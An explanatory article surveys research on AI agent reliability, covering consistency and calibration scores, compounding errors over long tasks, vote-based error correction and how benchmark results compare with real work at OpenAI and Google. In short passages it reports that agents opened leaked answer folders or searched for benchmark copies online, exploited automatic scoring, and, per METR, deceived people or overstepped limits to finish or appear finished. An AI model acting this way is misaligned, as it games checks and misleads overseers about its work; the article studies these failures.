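The final version also corrects a mistake in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. With five runs per task, the old formula overstated the variation between runs by a factor of 5/4. This made the score negative for every task without a unanimous result, and the software changed negative scores to zero. An agent that passed four runs out of five therefore scored zero on that task, the same as one that passed three. The preprint reported scores from 0.30 to 0.75, and the final averages range from 0.55 to 0.87, though new models and repairs to the scaffold account for some of the difference. The four most accurate models now score between 0.81 and 0.87. The tracker still describes outcome consistency as low, which seems less accurate for those four.

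The repairs to the GAIA scaffold stopped agents from opening a folder that contained the answers, learning the benchmark's name from file paths, and visiting websites that host copies. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier paper from Princeton, had recorded agents looking up a benchmark online instead of solving its tasks. The repairs also fixed faults that had held agents back, including a missing software component that made every spreadsheet task fail. The leaks would have raised accuracy and the faults would have lowered it, so the net effect is unclear. After these changes, the new models still improved faster in accuracy than in reliability.

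### Similar actions in a different order

When agents repeat a task, they are more consistent in the kinds of action they take than in the order they take them, a pattern the group calls "what but not when". On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a login form reject invalid entries. In one run it edits the web page, edits the server code, writes tests and runs them. In another it writes the tests first, then does the rest in the same order. Both runs contain the same four actions, so they score 1 for the mix of actions. To compare the order, the group counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Moving one action takes a deletion and an insertion, so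 the score for order is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

The task largely determines which tools an agent needs but often leaves their order open. When the model rates two next steps almost equally, a rounding difference can lead two runs to choose differently. The scaffold adds each step's result to the prompt, so the runs then continue from different histories. Larger models can solve a problem in more ways, and the group thinks this is why smaller models are often at least as consistent.

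Taking steps in a different order can be harmless, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will want an agent to explore. The order matters more when an agent opens a customer's account before checking the customer's identity, or deploys code before testing it. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, propose giving more weight to differences late in a run, because early ones often just reflect information gathering. The Princeton score weights early and late differences equally. In the overall score, variation in actions and resources counts for twice as much as variation in outcomes, so a user who cares only about results should look at outcome consistency separately.

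### Confidence that does not pick out the failures

To measure calibration, the group sorts results into bands by the agent's stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the success rate. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5.

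An agent that passes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30% that failed. Developers can improve calibration by training a model to be less confident overall, and the group suspects they have done so. Calibration can also improve because accuracy rises, even if the agent gets no better at recognizing its failures. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is off by 40 points when its accuracy is 50%, but by only 10 points when its accuracy is 80%.

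Discrimination requires the agent to recognise when a particular task is going wrong. This is difficult on GAIA because success may depend on whether the agent found the right web page. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.81 to 0.88, while discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Across Gemini's Pro models, calibration rose from 0.71 to 0.79 and discrimination fell from 0.75 to 0.72. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on both measures, partly because its confidence was consistently too low.

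The group suggests that τ-bench may be easier in this respect because the simulated customer's replies give the agent clues about whether the task is going well. In Princeton University's tracker, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 for discrimination on τ-bench, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5.2. The improvement isn't general even on τ-bench, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.57, below its predecessor's 0.67.

The Brier score shows how little some of these ratings are worth. With c for confidence between 0 and 1, and y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

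1 − the average of (c − y)²

If an agent with accuracy a reported a as its confidence on every task, it would score 1 − a(1 − a). Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 0.82 on GAIA this way, but its own confidence ratings scored 0.78, so they predicted its results less well than its average success rate alone would have.

### Assistance and automation

The group asks for much more reliability from agents that work unattended than from assistants whose work a person reviews. A programmer can ignore a coding assistant's poor suggestion, but an unattended agent's output takes effect without review, so every error becomes a real failure.

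Suppose a shop gets 1,000 refund requests a month and its agent handles 90% of them correctly. If all 100 errors involve orders in foreign currency, the owner can send those orders to an employee and leave the rest to the agent. If the errors could be in any order, someone has to check all 1,000 decisions, which is most of the work the shop hoped to save. Good discrimination would help even with poor calibration, because the shop could let the agent decide the half of the cases it was most confident about and have an employee review the others.

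Rabanser and colleagues want companies to set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they let an agent work unattended, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. For high-stakes work, the group asks for success rates of 99.9% or more. That threshold is a judgment about acceptable risk, and a shop may reasonably tolerate one small refund error in a hundred. Such high rates are also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent successes without a failure, far more than 26 airline tasks can provide.

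The argument also depends on reviewers catching mistakes, but the group itself says researchers still need to study automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

### Whether two benchmarks are enough

Both benchmarks use short tasks, with a time limit of ten minutes each on GAIA and five on τ-bench, so the results cannot show how reliability changes over the hours-long tasks in METR's suite. The τ-bench sample is also so small that one task can change an agent's outcome consistency by almost 0.04, more than the difference between GPT-5.2 (0.795) and GPT-5.5 (0.829).

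Faulty tasks also distort reliability scores. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so looks overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 52.8% on all 50 airline tasks to 71.8% on the 26 without faults, and its reliability score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. That gain in reliability was larger than the gain from moving to the next generation of the model.

The group also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. On its own leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, with the group's general-purpose scaffold, 42% with a specialised one, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, according to Princeton University. The GAIA runs used the general-purpose scaffold. A better one might raise reliability as well as accuracy, but the CORE-Bench scores measure only accuracy.

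Raj and colleagues independently tested agents on three other benchmarks, covering software repair, data transformation and tool use, and also found that high accuracy can hide serious inconsistency. Their robustness results were nearly the opposite of the Princeton group's. Their agents coped well with reworded instructions but broke down when the structure of the task changed, whereas the Princeton agents mostly coped with changed formats but varied widely in their response to rewording. The Princeton group changed formats by renaming fields and reformatting dates, while Raj and colleagues sometimes made the agent fetch the problem description from an issue tracker. There is therefore evidence of a gap between accuracy and consistency beyond GAIA and τ-bench, but the claim that wording is the main weakness does not generalise.

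The newest model in the tracker is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, which scored 0.84 on GAIA and 0.86 on τ-bench. The Princeton data cannot show whether later models have narrowed the gap.

### Whether accuracy will bring consistency with it

Some critics think reliability needs no separate measurement, because an agent that always succeeds is always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this applies only to agents that never fail, and that evaluators keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

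Under the study's formula, an agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. High accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency only when an agent succeeds on well over 90% of tasks, and no model in the study averaged more than 80% across the two benchmarks.

The formula also understates the progress of the past two years, because it scores repeated failure the same as repeated success. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku had an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76, while GPT-5.5 had 79.5% and 0.83. The consistency scores are similar, even though the older model consistently failed most tasks and the newer one consistently completed most of them. An airline would care much more about that difference than about the 0.07 gain in consistency. The difference would show up in pass^k, which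 counts only repeated success.

Robustness is different, because an agent with a perfect score on a fixed set of instructions could still be less accurate when users phrase their requests in other ways.

### Whether retries and checks can make up for an unreliable model

When an agent's failures vary from run to run, the operator can retry until an automatic check approves the result, but the quality of the check limits how reliable the approved results can be. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of independent attempts, and the check approves 95% of correct results but also 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it approves 76 correct results and 4 wrong ones. However many times the operator retries, only 95% of the approved results will be correct. For 99.9% to be correct, the check would have to approve fewer than 0.4% of wrong results. A program that compares a sum with a bank record might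 manage that. A second language model that reads the agent's work may not. Anthropic's evaluator, for example, approved applications in which it had already identified real faults.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that models often share training data and therefore make the same mistakes, so a vote among several agents is less informative than it looks. A supervising model has reliability problems too and might need its own supervisor. Fixed rules are more dependable but cover only the failures someone anticipated. They work best as narrow limits, such as a rule that blocks refunds larger than the customer's payment. They have to apply before the agent acts, because trying again cannot recover money that has already been sent.

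## Do errors compound as tasks get longer?

The Princeton group tested only short tasks, so its results don't show how reliable agents are on jobs that last hours. The evidence only partly supports the common expectation that reliability collapses on long tasks because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Some of the decline has other causes.

### The simplest model

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the probability of success is

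p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

The same formula makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to find H, the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s:

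H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If its accuracy rises to 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, although the agent could now do tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore warn that benchmarks made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is.

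The model assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that the agent never corrects its mistakes. All three assumptions can be false for real agents, which sometimes makes them more reliable than the model predicts.

### A half-life for agents

Steps are hard to count in real work, since one agent may rewrite a file in a single action and another in ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human time instead. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and an agent's 50% horizon, T, is its half-life. The probability of completing a task of human length t is

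S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

To find the horizon at any success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and take logarithms:

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. For 99%, the ratio is 0.0145. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon would be 83 seconds.

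Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which was within the margin of error of the predicted third.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task:

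S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37. If k is about 0.6, agents would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones. The agent with a 16-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds, instead of the 14 minutes the half-life model gives.

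Neither figure is dependable. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon, although much useful work requires that level of success.

### Tasks that always succeed and tasks that always fail

An agent's failure rate can fall across a set of tasks even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works on each one. Suppose it has a half-life of 1 hour on the harder half of its tasks and 16 hours on the easier half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Overall, it completes 45% of four-hour tasks, so a single half-life would predict 20% at eight hours. It completes 36% instead, because most of its successes at four hours are already on the easier tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

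Such differences can be large, as in METR's finding that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed about a third and varied on the rest. If the varying third had even odds on every run, the probability that five runs of a randomly chosen task all succeed would be

pass^5 = 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (1/2)^5 = 34%

An agent with even odds on every task would have a (1/2)^5, or 3%, chance of succeeding at the same task five times in a row. Another agent with the same 50% horizon could do so eleven times as often.

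The first agent would also gain less from retries. Given five attempts at each task, it would succeed at least once on 66% of them, compared with 97% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

### Whether the risk rises during a task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Failure rates that are constant within each task but differ between tasks can produce any of METR's curves with a slope β of 1 or less, and so can rates that rise within each task. Repeated runs provide more information. If the failure rate within a task is constant, completing the task twice carries the same total risk as completing one twice as long. If the risk rises towards the end, doubling the length more than doubles the total risk, so an agent is more likely to succeed twice at the original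 length than once at double the length.

Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs. For the typical frontier model, succeeding twice on a task was about as hard as succeeding once on a task 1.4 times as long in the January 2026 suite, or 1.3 times as long in the original one. No model showed clear evidence of a failure rate that falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in the original suite, the results suggested a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches so that a shared server fault could not cause matching results.

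The result is less secure in the newer suite. Only five of its frontier models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those showed clear evidence of a rising rate. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten frontier models showed clear evidence of a rise. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

Merlet Echavarría (2026), which Zhao cites, found that the horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when four runs all had to succeed than for a single run. If failure rates were constant within tasks, it would be four times shorter. The result fits Zhao's estimates, but it isn't independent support because it comes from the same METR data.

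The pattern may arise because errors accumulate as an agent works, or because longer tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take to do them suggests. METR tests each task at only one length, so its data cannot separate these explanations. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need to run agents on the same task cut off at several points.

### Four lengths of task

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how performance declines as tasks get longer, using a new set of 396 tasks spread evenly over four lengths and three fields. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The table gives averages for the simpler scaffold. The scores for each field run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit for completed parts of a task.

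| Human time | Tasks completed | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 min | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 min | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 min | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 120 min or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. Software scores halved, while document scores hardly changed. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas a software task of that length needs 15 to 25. How long a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail.

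Khanal and colleagues tested whether errors are independent by treating a long task as four short ones and a medium task as two. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so with independent errors it would complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of long tasks. It completed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks, so it would complete 28.6% of medium tasks, but it completed 12.1%. The researchers conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would allow, because an agent that makes a mistake tends to persist in it.

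The study's results table does not support this as a general rule. On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than the fourth power of their success rate on short tasks. DeepSeek V3, for example, was predicted to complete 74% of long tasks but completed 84.8%. Even Mistral Nemo completed 12.1%, against a prediction of 8%. The exponent of four is also an assumption. Long tasks in the study take a person at least six times as long as short ones, and a higher exponent would lower the predictions further.

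Khanal and colleagues also found that runs failed early more often on longer tasks. GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it completed even the first part of the task 1% of the time on short tasks and 25% of the time on very long ones. They attribute this to errors that lead to further errors. But an agent has little time to accumulate errors before finishing the first part, so the longest tasks may have been harder from the start. Some long runs may also have failed because they reached the study's limit of 120,000 tokens (word fragments) of input per run.

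### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

Sinha and colleagues separated these effects with a simpler task. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number, and asked it to keep a running total as they named one word at a time. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model tested this way, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without an error. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. Incorrect earlier totals could not explain this drop, because the researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

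Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. With a completely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at step 100, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text may continue a history full of mistakes by making more. Larger models handled long histories better but were still affected by errors in them.

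Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at step 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Most leading agents now run on reasoning models, so this form of self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was for earlier models.

Self-conditioning may still occur in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs and estimated that 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household resembled it. They looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, which they admit is a subjective judgment. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't find another approach.

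One remedy is to show the model less of its history. In the adding task, accuracy improved when the model saw only its most recent steps. That works because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. But in the shop owner's repair job, an instruction from the first minute may still matter hours later.

Keeping notes does not always help either. Khanal and colleagues' second scaffold let the agent write notes, which it then saw at every step. On the two longer groups of tasks, the notes made six of the ten models worse and none better. Kimi K2.5's average score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The notes took up steps and space in the context window and used up the study's token limit, so a better note system might do less harm.

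Correcting an agent's history can be worse than leaving it alone if the mistake has already had an effect. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly menu. They edited the record of the agent's actions and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 such points.

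Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised the new agent's accuracy on the next few entries to 66%, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. Rewriting the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, while leaving the wrong one in the grid, lowered accuracy to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited record. The note was true and the rewritten record was false, but the note also came from the user and made clear that work remained, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences explains the results.

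A second experiment used simulated everyday apps. When an agent's change to a database failed, the completion rate was 45% if a message truthfully reported the failure and 28% if it falsely reported success. When the change succeeded, the success message raised the completion rate from 38% to 49%.

Errors can carry over when a scaffold compacts an agent's history or hands the job to another agent. If the summary wrongly lists the checkout page as live, the agent working from it has no reason to deploy the page. The scaffold should check the summary against the actual state of the site, though this is easier for a deployed page than for a claim such as "the customer is satisfied".

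### Noticing and repairing errors

Agents repair many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed, and reopened the airline's site.

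Recovery rates ranged from 46% to 66% among the three models that did desktop tasks. On a separate set of web tasks, GPT-5 recovered from 66 of 201 errors, or 33%. The tasks and scaffolds differed, so the lower rate does not show that GPT-5 was worse at recovering from errors.

An agent is considerably more likely to finish a long task if it can repair its own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. To reach 90%, it would have to repair about nine mistakes in ten.

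Duan and colleagues also found that agents that had recovered from an error were more likely to recover from later errors of the same type. They suggest that the earlier repair helps. But an agent that fixes an error once could probably fix that type of error from the start, so the pattern does not show that the agent learned during the task.

An agent can fix only the mistakes it notices, and many produce no warning. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their starting points, agents declared the task complete 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases (37%), the grid still contained a wrong value that the system had told the agent was stored. That message confirmed only that the entry had gone through.

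*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction without an external check does not reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their running total at every step, some improved at first but then filled their context windows sooner, and others made arithmetic mistakes during the check. An agent can learn things from a failed software test or a bank balance that it could not learn by rereading its own work.

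### Checked steps and voting

Khanal and colleagues also recommend splitting a long task into short ones, arguing that an agent's success rate on the whole task would then approach its rate on short tasks. But splitting alone does not achieve this if every part has to succeed. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of short tasks, so it would complete four in a row 74% of the time, which is less than the 79.8% it achieved on very long tasks.

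Checking each part of a task before starting the next helps only if the check catches errors and a retry has a real chance of success. With a perfect check and one independent retry on each of four parts, DeepSeek V3 would complete all four 98% of the time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied an extreme form of this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

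Their system, MAKER, used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the call until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, which must be above one half, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the probability that the right answer wins is

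1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The probability of completing n steps is the probability that the vote picks the right answer at one step, raised to the power n. For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 99%. For an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right, a lead of two gives a 37% chance of completing a million steps, and a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. MAKER required a lead of three and solved the puzzle without an error.

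The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost per step rises slowly as the task gets longer. But the system has to vote after every step or nearly every step. If each call produced many moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the cost of reaching agreement would rise exponentially with the number of moves.

Voting works without an answer key only if the right answer is the most common one. That fails if the model repeats the same mistakes across votes. In an early test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move was wrong both times. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about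 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors weaken a vote. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of three voters, they are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.5, three voters are worth only 1.5. Letting the models debate first made this worse in the paper's experiments, because they agreed more often on wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which treats MAKER's voting as a form of error correction, leaves general debate out of its main theory because the messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

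Adding voters does not solve the problem if they all fail on the same steps. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a hidden state that changes every voter's error rate at once. For instance, if one step in a thousand misleads most of the voters, no number of votes can raise the chance of completing 100 steps much above 90%, and a million-step task will almost certainly fail.

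Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly in their adding task, possibly because their voters all continued from the same growing history, while MAKER gave its voters only the current position.

The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, each move had one right answer under it, and a short description of the disks was all the next call needed. In most long jobs, someone first has to work out the steps, and two good answers may look different. The group has begun to test a version in which agents propose ways to divide a task and vote on them, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. A wrong product is easy to detect, but a poor division of a software project may not show until the team puts the parts together.

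## Do test results carry over to real work?

Most tests of agents share some of the advantages of MAKER's puzzle. Their designers choose tasks that a program can set up and mark, which isn't possible for much paid work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how well agents handle work from their own staff. The results look far worse than METR's horizons, although part of the difference may be due to how each organisation measures success and time.

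### What a test task leaves out

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In a test based on the broken checkout page, the agent would get a folder with the code, the error log and an instruction to make foreign postcodes work. The real shop owner may know only that sales abroad have dropped. Someone has to trace the drop to the checkout page, find out that the postcode rules come from a courier's system, and decide whether to fix the page or change courier. The test would not measure whether an agent can do those steps.

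Automatic scoring narrows the task further, because only qualities that a program can check affect the score. Agents can also exploit the scoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it.

Training probably widens the gap between test results and real work. Reinforcement learning has produced big gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Automatically marked tasks therefore test agents on the kind of work they have practised most. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the design of METR's benchmark isn't good enough for its role as the leading indicator of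 AI progress.

METR's own findings also depend on the kind of task. According to its progress report, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as when rewriting an existing program, looking for security flaws or making code faster. In MirrorCode, one of METR's benchmarks, agents have recreated complex programs in a different language without seeing the original code, a job that would take a person weeks. Agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary.

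Tests can be harder than real work in one way. When an instruction is ambiguous, the shop's agent can ask the owner what it means, but an agent in METR's suite can't ask anyone.

### Scoring the whole piece of work

METR's August 2025 research update on algorithmic and holistic evaluation compared automated test results with a review of the code itself. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the automated tests on 38% of the tasks, but when METR reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would, it found nothing that was ready to use as it stood. Even work that passed the tests had faults such as missing documentation, inadequate tests of its own, or code that would be hard to maintain.

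The drop from 38% to zero exaggerates how much of the work was wasted. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes on average to bring the passing work up to standard, roughly a third of the time people needed for a whole task. A programmer who reviews everything anyway would still save time, but an operator who wants to let the agent work unsupervised would have no acceptable results.

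The sample is small and the model dates from early 2025. Later models may write tidier code, and operators can use a program to enforce formatting rules. Judging whether a change fits the rest of a project is harder to automate, so the two scores probably still differ somewhat.

### Tasks that call for judgment

For its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that require judgment and are relevant to whether AI can automate AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

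Even so, models have improved at evaluation design. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated models as clearly below the bar. The new rating and the finding that no design was useful can both be right only if the bar is lower than usefulness, perhaps at the level of a competent draft. It would also help to know how many proposals from human experts METR's staff would accept, since researchers discard many of their own ideas too.

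The test with philosophical arguments has a human comparison. It is probably related to Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that was one of five tasks METR (2026) used to evaluate Opus 5.5 before release. If the correct score for an argument is the one careful human readers gave it, a model can lose marks for holding an unusual opinion as well as for reasoning badly.

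It is hard to measure trends on tasks like these because expert scoring is slow and experts disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, of the Princeton group, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### What OpenAI and Google report about their own use

Companies can avoid some of these problems by studying the work their employees already give to agents. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) has the most detailed figures. The subtitle refers to how AI can be strong at one task and weak at a similar one.

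OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an earlier post in the series, explains how the company measures success. An AI classifier reads records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. This method covers real work, but a model estimates the task lengths, whereas METR times people on much of its suite. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also favours tasks that are easy to verify, so OpenAI's figures may still overstate how well agents perform.

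The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results from November. The share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose between March and October.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers had also changed what they delegated by October, so the agents may not have been twice as good. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work and raised the share of training-run checks from a fifth to a half, average success would rise from 36% to 52% with no change in the agents.

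Agents did better with human help. In the six months before the September post, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's claim can be true even though agents working alone completed only about a third of 4–8 hour tasks in October.

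OpenAI's researchers find this help valuable. The Rundown AI reports that in October the average researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. But running time doesn't show that the output was good, and researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment.

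Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) was more cautious. It found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development, but said that some components were becoming automated while people remained involved. Agents could be good at those components without speeding up the whole process much. If they write code much faster but researchers still wait for computers or for decisions about what to try next, the whole process may hardly speed up.

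### Naam's comparison

Naam compares the data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Newer models often have an ECI score before they have a reliable METR horizon, so forecasters estimate the horizon from the score. For the best models on 1 September 2026, this method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about 9 minutes).

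When Naam matches the estimate to the models behind each company's data, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The choice of model and date therefore accounts for most of the size of the larger ratios.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check, because METR's formula has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, and two success rates are enough to solve for both. The calculation below assigns each group of tasks a single length, the geometric mean of the group's lower and upper limits (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). For comparison, the last row projects Opus 4.6's February horizons (about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%) to October, using METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

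| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Inside OpenAI, March | 51 min | 13 min |
| Inside OpenAI, October | 2.2 h | 16 min |
| METR's trend, October | 56 h | 5.4 h |

The 16-minute estimate is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so OpenAI's data do support a very short horizon at 80%. But the estimate is fragile because it lies far below the 2-hour tasks used to calculate it. Changing the October success rates by one percentage point in opposite directions can move it to 9 or 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is steadier, and METR's trend is about 25 times higher there too, so the gap is not just a result of Naam's choice of 80%.

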